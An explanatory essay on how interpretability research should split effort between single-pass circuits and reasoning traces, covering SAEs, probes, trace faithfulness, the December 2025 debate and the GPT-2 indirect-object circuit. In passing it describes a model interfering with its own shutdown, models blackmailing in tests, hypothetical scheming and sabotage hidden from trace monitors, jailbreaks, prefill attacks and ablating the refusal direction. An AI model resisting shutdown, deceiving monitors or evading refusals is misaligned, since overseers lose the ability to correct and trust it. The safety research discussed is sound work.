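# Circuits or Reasoning Traces: How Interpretability Research Should Divide Its Effort

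## Circuits, reasoning traces and the question of where to spend effort

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Developers train a network by running it on an enormous amount of data and adjusting it slightly, trillions of times, to improve its predictions. This process, rather than a programmer, sets the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. For each input, the network also computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers but mostly do not know what they mean.

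Interpretability researchers built their main tools to explain how a language model predicts a single token (a word or part of one). The most capable models now generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and many also run programs, read files and act on the results. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued that most approaches in the field implicitly study single predictions and do not carry over to reasoning models, although most of the interesting behaviour of frontier models involves reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, estimated in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the field has a couple of hundred people. With so few researchers, more work on single predictions largely means less work on reasoning, and vice versa.

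### What happens in a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input tokens to a prediction of the next token. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in a large model. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors instead of replacing them, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing itself.

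A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information between token positions. It computes a weight for every earlier position, collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current position. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some researchers say feed-forward network) handles each position separately. Its first matrix compares the vector with a large number of learned patterns, and its second adds a corresponding output for each pattern that matches, which is why some researchers treat these blocks as a kind of look-up memory for facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the arithmetic of layer $l$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

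$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

where $x^l$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Because the blocks only add, a researcher can split the final score into the contributions of individual heads and MLP blocks.

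### Features, circuits and interventions

The individual entries of an activation vector rarely mean much. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in the space of possible vectors, that stands for a concept a human can name. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda compares this to a map whose meaningful axes run diagonally, so that up, down, left and right look like a jumble until someone finds the right rotation. Rotation alone is not enough, because a network with perhaps ten thousand numbers per vector may hold millions of concepts. The network represents them as slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

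A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary,

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where each $f_j$ is a feature direction, $a_j$ is the strength of that feature on this input, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. The match is approximate, and Nanda expects that researchers will only ever get noisy, partial versions of the full list.

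Researchers who already know which concept to look for can use simpler tools. A probe is a basic classifier trained on activations, for instance to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Nanda's team tried this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with requests it would normally refuse. The models often complied, but their activations still represented the request as harmful, and probes detected this about 99.9% of the time. Nanda warned that the figure sounds better than it is, because attackers had so far had little opportunity to try to defeat such probes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Refusal is a convenient target because, as a project led by Andy Arditi found, models represent it largely along a single direction.

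A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that this is a correlation and that the model may not use the information. To learn what the model uses, researchers intervene causally. They change an activation, hold everything else fixed, and observe the output. In activation patching, a common form of this method, a researcher might ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played and replace the activations at one component with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that component carries the relevant fact.

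Interventions can also mislead researchers about why they work. Nanda recalls a well-known study in which David Bau's group altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome for anyone visiting the tower, so it looked as if the researchers had edited a stored fact. Later work suggested that they had instead added a much stronger new fact that overrode the old one. After an irrelevant remark about the Eiffel Tower, the model also gave Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace.

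A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. To find one, a researcher picks a narrow behaviour, uses interventions to rule out the parts of the network that don't affect it, and then tries to explain what each remaining part does. Elhage and colleagues found a clean example in toy models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. An attention head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in the second layer uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. If a text has already mentioned "Barack Obama", for example, a second "Barack" leads to "Obama". GPT-3, which was already in use when they wrote, had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLP blocks, and they said they had made much less progress on MLP blocks. Researchers have since studied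 larger models using attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

### From one pass to a long trace

A language model produces text by repeating the forward pass. Each pass yields probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one token from them and adds it to the input for the next pass. A reasoning model runs in the same way, but its developers have trained it to generate a long intermediate text before its answer because this helps it solve harder problems. That text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 48-layer model whose responses to difficult maths questions averaged 4,208 tokens, and so took an average of more than four thousand forward passes.

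Reasoning training may change when a model reasons more than whether it can reason. In one study that Google DeepMind's team supervised, models before and after this training differed in a few habits, such as backtracking. The earlier model could also do these things if researchers forced it to begin with a word like "wait", but it was poor at choosing when to do them.

The important step for interpretability is the one between forward passes. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a sampled token. Each token lets the model run through its layers again on a new input, which adds serial depth (the number of computation steps that must happen one after another) and allows more complex algorithms than a single pass could. Sampling is also random, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge early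 and stay different. Many single-pass tools estimate how a tiny change in an activation would alter the output, and this calculation fails at the sampling step, which is a random choice among discrete tokens.

The DeepMind team nevertheless sees a deep analogy between activations, which are the intermediate states between a prompt and the next token, and the sentences of a trace, which are intermediate states between a prompt and a final answer. Bogdan and colleagues had already used the sentence as their unit of analysis. They consider the single-pass framework too fine-grained for a model that takes its own output as input, and they prefer sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. The analogy is limited because each of those four thousand passes still has its own activations, which may hold information that never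 appears in the trace. Latent reasoning models, whose intermediate reasoning consists of vectors instead of text, would leave no written trace to read.

An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs in a loop until a task is done. Its trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, its actions and the results the tools return. Some of the text in a trajectory therefore comes from outside the model. When a coding agent runs a test and receives an error message, its next action depends on that message, so an explanation of the action may have to start with a file that someone else wrote. Agents are also harder to experiment on, because a researcher who reruns one from its fortieth step has to restore the files and accounts as they were at that step, along with the text.

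### Reading a trace and testing it

A trace has one enormous attraction over activations, which is that people can read it. How much the reading is worth depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the causes of the model's answer. (Sharkey and colleagues also apply the word to circuits, for how well a proposed circuit matches the behaviour of the full model. In the cases below it refers to traces only.)

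Ordinary training does not guarantee that reasoning traces are faithful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda compares the trace to a notepad and points out that training rewards useful notes, whether or not they are honest. A person multiplying six by five doesn't need the notepad and could write anything on it, but most people need it to multiply 7,853 by 8,427.5698, and someone looking over their shoulder could tell roughly what they were doing. Models do produce unfaithful traces on easy questions. Researchers asked models whether one chemical element had a higher atomic number than another, then asked again with the two elements swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, and its trace supported the answer with selected facts without mentioning the order of the names.

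A question that looks hard may not be hard for the model, which may guess the answer or have memorised it, and then write out reasoning that played no part in producing it. Nanda responds by asking for less than full faithfulness. In his view, the important question for safety is whether a model could carry out something like sabotage without revealing it in the trace, and sabotage presumably requires written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for the models of 2025, but it gets weaker as models become able to do more in a single pass. Nanda estimated that the technique would remain useful for perhaps one to three more years.

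Even a perfectly faithful trace does not show which of its sentences influenced the answer. Suppose a model working through a maths problem writes that its last step may have been wrong. That sentence could look like the turning point yet have changed nothing, because the model would have caught the error two lines later anyway. Reading the trace cannot settle this, but resampling may. Bogdan and colleagues cut a trace just before a sentence and generate 100 continuations, then generate 100 more with the sentence left in, and compare the final answers. If the two sets of answers look alike, the sentence had little influence. They also measured which earlier sentences the model's attention heads weight most heavily, but they note that such weights do not establish cause.

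These tests also have problems. Google DeepMind's team observes that a resampled trace often diverges so much from the original that there is little to compare step by step. Editing a sentence by hand avoids that, but it inserts text the model would not have generated in that context (called off-policy text), and the model's response to such text may be a poor guide to how it treats its own. So researchers generally use both methods. They first read traces to form hypotheses, because reading takes little effort, and then test those hypotheses by changing something.

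### Three questions and two disputes

The cases in the following sections bear on three questions, one of which is where the computation that matters for safety takes place. Google DeepMind's team imagines a frontier model that introduces a security vulnerability into critical monitoring code. Its developers need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because scheming would call for an alarm and a thorough repair, and confusion for a milder response. The cause could be stated explicitly in the trace. It could also lie in a single forward pass that fixed the decision before the model began justifying it in the trace, in a badly worded instruction, or in a result that a tool returned.

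Some single-pass tools carry over to reasoning traces more easily than others. A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so running it throughout a long trace takes very little extra compute, though long texts create other difficulties. Circuits are much harder to adapt. It is hard to draw one in which one node is "the model generates the word *wait*" and another is "the word *wait* already appears in the text". The DeepMind team accepts that it might be enough to apply existing tools to the few passes that matter, but nobody has a reliable way to find those passes.

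Two disputes about how to divide effort are often confused. The first is about how much understanding to aim for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the goal as something like a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, defends this kind of ambition, arguing that networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans, and so should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists study undeterred. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which the DeepMind team explained its change of course, argues that near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach. The team thinks researchers do better to measure their work against proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models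 that stand in for a real safety goal. The post does not say that ambitious work should stop, and Nanda describes it in his own ranking as high-risk and high-reward.

The other dispute is about whether to study single forward passes or reasoning traces. It is mostly separate from the argument about ambition, though the Stanford essay's case for optimism is weaker for traces. A forward pass is more or less a closed and deterministic system, but a sampled trace is not deterministic, and an agent with a web browser is not closed. The pragmatic-vision post says that people can accept its approach to research and still disagree about where to apply it, and there are examples of every combination. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer the forward pass, while an engineer who builds a probe to catch misuse works on the same forward pass without that ambition. Nanda's team worked on traces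 with equally practical aims when it investigated a model that had interfered with its own shutdown, and stopped once it had an answer. Someone might also want the complete algorithm behind a trace thousands of tokens long. The DeepMind team has posed a problem of this kind and says it does not know how to give a satisfying answer.

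## The December 2025 exchange over research priorities

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two posts, one on how to do research and one on which problems to work on, explaining why it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Four days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in a post he described as his personal opinion. Other researchers argued with DeepMind's team in the comments, and David Bau responded in a talk at a NeurIPS workshop the same month. Most of the exchange was about how much understanding to aim for. DeepMind's side made the case for studying reasoning traces, which Gao's post does not discuss.

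### Proxy tasks and simple methods first

The DeepMind team had been changing course for about a year. Introducing his September 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team was milder in December, calling complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and saying it could not rule out success with more time and investment.

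*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the post on method, describes a procedure in which researchers start with a theory of change, an account of how their work would help advanced AI turn out well. They then pick what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would bring this outcome closer. The goal usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet, so they also choose a proxy task on a current model.

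Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this order in a project the team supervised. Training data sometimes contains misleading cues that developers can't realistically remove, such as hints that could let a capable model tell it is in training. The North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. For the proxy task, Casademunt and Juang trained a model on data in which every example contained an unwanted cue, and tried to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked removed the part of the activations corresponding to the unwanted concept during training. Because the task was fixed, they could tell which methods worked.

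The team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. The team also warns that people can optimise for a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. For example, a lie detector that only picks up explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss any serious deception.

Proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In one that the team admires, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to discover it. The team notes as a weakness that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, because the researchers had the training data and a small part of it was obviously suspicious. A testable prediction can also serve as a proxy task. For example, if refusal depends on a single direction in the activations, removing that direction should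 make a model comply with harmful requests.

Once researchers have a task, the team wants them to try the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the reasoning trace, steering and probing. They should develop a new method only after these have failed, and then compare it with them. In its shutdown investigation, the team only read the trace and reworded the instructions. Which methods are simple depends on the tools a group already has, so a group that can easily produce attribution graphs should treat them as a standard method. The team prefers simple methods partly for engineering reasons, since each added component on a large model brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs.

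The team says it no longer believes that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous. It had understood mechanistic interpretability as using internals to explain behaviour, but now includes any work that either uses internals or explains behaviour. Reading a trace therefore qualifies because it can explain behaviour, and steering qualifies because it uses internals, even if it explains nothing. This change made it easier for an interpretability team to work on traces.

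### Why the team moved away from sparse autoencoders

The day after the posts came out, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which he began with case studies that had influenced his thinking. The longest case study in the post on method is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. The team had hoped SAEs would turn any activation into a list of concepts people could read, which would have made many other problems easier.

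The team judged progress by how closely an SAE could reproduce the original activations while using only a few features. Some new designs improved this score, and SAEs still worked when researchers scaled them to frontier models. But nobody knew what a given score meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been an excellent result but was very unlikely, and the team could not tell what a somewhat smaller error implied about the usefulness of SAEs. The team says it learned little about its original question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the method.

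The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, where researchers try to remove a piece of knowledge from a model. The team cites a counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, but adds that the SAE did worse on the English-only data. In Anthropic's work on test awareness, SAEs did not beat a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

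SAEs did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study hallucination when they came across features that seemed to track whether the model could recall any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, or give that response to a simple question. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, but that researchers with a specific question are better off building a dataset for it. The team cut back on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

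These results are good evidence about SAEs as practical tools, especially because they come from a team that had expected the opposite. They are weaker evidence against the goal of full understanding, because SAEs are only one route to it. The team's broader case for pessimism includes other obstacles, such as self-repair. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so the experiment doesn't reliably show what the disabled component did.

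### Where to explore, and the claim about reasoning models

The team allows a researcher to start a project from curiosity rather than a task, provided that they set a time limit in advance and work in what the team calls a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view and resembles important aspects of future systems. The team aims for two weeks, pausing every few days to ask what the main idea is, and recommends extending the limit no more than once. At the end, the researcher looks for a task that the new insight helps with. If an honest search finds none, the team advises moving on.

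The final test should rest on more than interpretability's own concepts. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that affects the output and appears to represent test awareness. The team considers this weaker evidence than finding that a steering vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model blackmails someone.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's study of backtracking before and after reasoning training started as this kind of exploration. They compared the two models' next-token probabilities and found that the large differences came mostly at the start of some sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". To test whether the earlier model mainly lacked the timing for backtracking, they let it write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. At those points, they used a steering vector to make the earlier model backtrack. The combination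 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team leaves GPT-2 Small, toy models and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have some problem) off its list of robustly useful settings. It considers them so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team says projects on them can still be great, but it expects such projects to have a more convincing goal and task. It can therefore also praise the hidden-goal experiment, which used a model organism but had a specific test from the beginning.

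One commenter thought artificial models, or model organisms, would often be more informative than real ones, because future systems will differ so much from today's. In a prefill attack, for instance, a researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works on current models partly because they don't check for it. A model trained to expect the attack might give a better idea of whether the attack will keep working. By the end of the thread, participants mostly agreed that real models are better for open exploration and that model organisms can be good for testing one narrow thing.

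In the companion post on which problems to choose, Google DeepMind's team calls the interpretability of reasoning models "extremely neglected" and says the field is "dropping the ball". Its main reason is that existing tools were made for single forward passes, while frontier models' behaviour mostly involves reasoning. It also expects more easy discoveries where fewer people have looked, and thinks a researcher could have a large impact much more easily by working on reasoning models than on SAEs. The team's claim of neglect is an impression that it did not support with a count of papers or people.

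The team is optimistic about making progress here despite the unsolved maths problem, and points to work it supervised on resampling traces. Its aims are modest, because researchers investigating one harmful action only need evidence for or against a specific explanation of that action. They don't have to prove that the model would never misbehave, which would be much harder.

The companion post also gives a reason not to rely on traces for too long. The team thinks the field will probably move to latent reasoning models, because vectors can carry much more information than tokens. It thinks this move would break the monitoring of written reasoning, and it wants interpretability researchers to find a replacement, perhaps a way to translate the vectors back into ordinary language. But it could not tell which latent reasoning models available at the time resembled those that companies would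 eventually deploy.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Gao compares researchers who settle for partial understanding to programmers who debug with print statements. These programmers print a value, rerun the program and learn a little each time, but the picture they build up can be confusing or wrong. With a debugger, which lets them pause the program and inspect its state, they may notice several false assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which hypothesis is right, for example when a model may be scheming.

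In Gao's comparison, DeepMind's shutdown investigation was debugging with print statements, and it worked. But the team describes the investigation as an attempt on an easier problem, and agrees that a model which schemes while evading detection may leave no conclusive evidence. The comparison is therefore a good account of how valuable a debugger for frontier models would be, but it does not help estimate how likely researchers are to build one in time.

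Gao also argues that understanding stays useful as AI changes. He thinks advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. A developer who knows why a method works can better predict which changes would break it. The DeepMind team, replying to a similar objection in its post, thinks the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models if they arrive soon. It also thinks it is hard to know in advance which scientific findings will transfer to a new kind of system, but grants that foundational work makes more sense for someone who expects a big change. Gao's argument is therefore strongest if advanced AI is both distant and unlike today's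 models.

Both sides want research to have feedback, but they disagree about what should provide it. Gao proposes two main kinds of measurement. To check an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and see whether the model's performance suffers. To check a circuit, they can test whether it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, which Gao calls circuit faithfulness. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that he and others can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones. He sees this as healthy for a field because it leaves plenty of room to improve.

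As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One, from 2022, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and the researchers did not attempt to explain the MLP blocks. The other, from his group's models with mostly zero weights, needed about half a dozen channels and neurons and passed a slightly stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is awkward, because his group trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model. He guesses that his group's techniques could be extended to existing models.

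The DeepMind team would judge this work by whether it helps with tasks outside interpretability. Its experience with SAEs gives some reason for that, since a score improved for months without anyone learning what the improvement was good for. Gao's tests improve on reconstruction error by checking whether an explanation is right, but they don't measure how much an explanation of a small model will help with a large one.

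His answer is to start with small models and work up. He thinks that with better measurements, researchers could produce an interpretable GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT models, and that studying it would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find recurring patterns and use them to make their methods more efficient. A technique that could never run on a frontier model might therefore still be essential to developing one that could. This conflicts directly with the DeepMind team's doubts about small models. The two sides predict different things about whether lessons from small models will carry over to larger ones, and existing results do not settle which side is right.

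A commenter under Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is even a coherent goal. If it means that one person understands everything about the system, it is impossible, because AI systems absorb so much detail about the world that no human mind could hold it. Perhaps the person only has to be able to answer any given question, with plenty of time. But to be certain of an answer they would have to rule out some hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it wrong, which brings all the detail back. If the goal is only to have more robust answers than simpler methods provide, self-repair makes even that hard in practice, and the commenter saw little reason to go on calling it ambitious. (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related position, that faithful explanations become more complex along with the systems they explain until they are useless.)

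The same commenter liked most of the research Gao described, thought much of it more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems, and wanted it in the field's portfolio. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible and that he has no watertight definition of it. The objection therefore counts more against the slogan of full understanding than against the research programme.

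### Can researchers plan for impact?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses projects. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important scientific contributions. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

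The DeepMind team partly agrees. It says that basic science may well produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, that its own members disagree about how much to prioritise it, and that some of the field should pursue it. Its rules for exploratory projects also require less foresight than Ngo's examples suggest, since a researcher can find the useful task afterwards. Ngo's objection is stronger against the two-week limit, which could easily end a slow idea too early. But Newton and Darwin are examples of curiosity that succeeded, and the team argues that it is hard to tell beforehand which long pursuits will. It describes the limit as a point to decide consciously whether to continue.

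Ngo then made a broader complaint, which he said was not primarily about this team, that too few people in AI safety were doing science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at such science. He saw pragmatic interpretability as more like engineering, and worried that it might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. He added that Ngo's "engineering" included much of what most people would call science. After several rounds, Ngo withdrew some of his phrasing but still held that only principled work is reliably beneficial. They disagree about how much safety is achievable without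 a deep theory of intelligence, and interpretability results are unlikely to resolve that soon.

Another commenter added that curiosity was also a main driver of AI progress, so following it in this field is not automatically harmless.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), based on his workshop talk, uses the history of Venetian glass to argue for curiosity. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope that could show distant ships to the Venetian Senate, and then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to look there. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart and inspect.

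A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, as he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the post. The corrected story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice, which also favours curiosity in a well-chosen area. The two still differ in their aims. Bau wants to know what thinking is, while the DeepMind team accepts that North Stars are less useful to someone with a goal like "further scientific understanding of networks", but would still want that person to test their insights against something objective.

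Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic shows that the looser style can work on frontier models. Lindsey described his approach to the DeepMind team, which included it in its post. His group, five people at the time, takes an interesting question and tries things until it works out what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. One project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character that a chatbot presents. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main axis of variation in their data seemed to correspond to being the Assistant. This gave them something to test, such as whether holding a model at the Assistant end of the axis would make it harder to jailbreak.

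The DeepMind team concedes that this project might have failed if Lu's group had insisted on proxy tasks from the beginning. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team to excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting. It expects that many of its readers have neither advantage. That is plausible, but it makes the two-week rule advice for researchers without those advantages rather than a general finding about how discoveries happen.

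*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a field can't measure its progress by both understanding and practical results, because the practical measure takes over, and that researchers should commit to one or the other. Lindsey's team is some evidence that they don't have to choose. The concern about incentives is still reasonable, and Gao raises a version of it, saying that nobody wants to publish a more rigorous circuit if the result looks no more impressive than the last one.

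Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of his 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety. He thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and said the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He thought the field had deferred too much to a few admired people. "Entirely foreseeable" seems too strong, since the DeepMind team expected SAEs to do well on practical tasks and learned otherwise by trying them. If Hendrycks is right, the field put too much effort into reverse-engineering. That would be a reason to move people out of it, but not evidence that they should work on reasoning traces.

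### Where the next researcher should go

Much of the apparent conflict comes from reading the DeepMind team's claim as a verdict on how the whole field should divide its effort. The team was making a claim about the marginal researcher, the next person who has to decide what to work on. Let $V(a,p)$ be the total value the field produces with $a$ people on ambitious work and $p$ on pragmatic work. The team's claim is that, at the current values of $a$ and $p$,

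$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p} > \frac{\partial V}{\partial a}$$

or in words, that one more person would add more value on the pragmatic side. The best overall split is a different quantity. It is the combination of $a$ and $p$ that makes $V$ as large as possible for a fixed number of people, and if both kinds of work are worth doing and have diminishing returns, it normally lies where the two sides of the inequality are equal. Someone who thinks that 70% of the field should do ambitious work could therefore agree with the DeepMind team, if they believe the current figure is 90%. Gao could be right that full understanding has an enormous payoff and the next researcher might still do more good elsewhere.

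The argument depends on roughly how many people work on each approach, and nobody knows this well. The DeepMind team has the impression that most interpretability researchers favour curiosity-driven basic science because they find it appealing, but it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. This figure is uncertain because the survey's *Other interpretability* page gives the same number and the same list of people, including the philosopher David Chalmers, for a catch-all category that includes physics-inspired methods. Dividing the figure by Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred people in the field would therefore not give a meaningful share. The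 figure also does not separate work on traces from work on single passes.

The same reasoning applies to traces. If reasoning models are neglected, the next researcher should probably study them, even if circuits deserve a large share of the total effort. But this argument weakens as more researchers act on it. The DeepMind team said it looked forward to a time when it would no longer consider its approach neglected.

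### Developments since the exchange

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind has kept its new strategy. They describe the results of applying SAEs to practical tasks as primarily negative and say the interpretability team moved most of its effort to other topics. The team has worked on probes and helped put them into Google's production defences against misuse, investigated suspicious behaviour for signs of malign intent, and built agents that describe to safety researchers how a technique has changed a model. Shah and Farquhar believe the change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research outside the company, though they give no measurements. If they are right, the case for assigning the next researcher to pragmatic work is somewhat weaker now than it was in December 2025.

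The team continued some work on SAEs. Three weeks after its posts, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of tools for studying Google's open Gemma 3 models. The collection includes SAEs and skip-transcoders, which approximate the computation of an MLP block using a small number of features. This fits the team's stated position that SAEs are useful for some purposes but had been receiving too much of the field's attention.

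On the ambitious side, Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) page lists a model from OpenAI's sparse circuits work as a February 2026 release, with an interface for browsing the model's features. OpenAI's introduction to the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, calls it "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before anyone fully understands the company's most powerful models.

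Other groups have since tested parts of Gao's programme. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method that found readable explanations for up to 20–30% of the high-impact nonzero weights in sparse models, against 0–3% in ordinary ones, though this still leaves most of those weights unexplained. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse models still take substantially more compute to train and are difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This supports the DeepMind team's view that inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Gao had not claimed that they would, so the findings don't refute his argument about stepping stones, but they suggest that even the early steps are hard.

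There is also some evidence on Gao's guess about existing models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained existing models further to make their attention sparse. For GPT-2, the important connections in the sparse version overlapped with those in the original more than chance would predict, but only to a limited degree. The extra training had partly reorganised the computation, so an explanation of the sparse model does not necessarily explain the original. This result does not rule out the other techniques Gao had in mind, including one that ties a sparse model's internal representations to those of an existing model.

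Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of Google DeepMind's interpretability work is to prepare for models whose reasoning traces are no longer readable, including latent reasoning models. The company has begun by studying the transparency of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model.

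## Circuits traced in single forward passes, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Leo Gao defended full understanding as a research goal in December 2025, he measured progress by comparing two circuits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues published the older one in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They believed their work was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and was already old and small by 2022 standards.

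### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The task is to supply the last word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The researchers chose the task partly because a person can easily write down a method for it: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and give the one that remains.

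To find the heads involved, the researchers ran the model on each sentence and again on a version with three unrelated names, which has the same grammar but nothing to indicate which name is correct. They then copied one head's activations from the second run into the first and let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final scores. If the correct name's margin fell sharply, the head influenced the target directly. They call this method path patching. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate direct influence because it also picks up effects that pass through other heads. The researchers started at the output and worked backwards, looking each time for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

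Three heads in the later layers raise the score of the correct name. At the last word of the sentence, these "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

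The next step was to explain why these heads pick Mary. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. Path patching into the name movers' queries revealed four more heads, which attend to the second "John" and change the queries so that the name movers give less weight to both occurrences of "John". These four heads depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some of those attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had found in toy models, where they predict the next token by copying. In this circuit, their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John".

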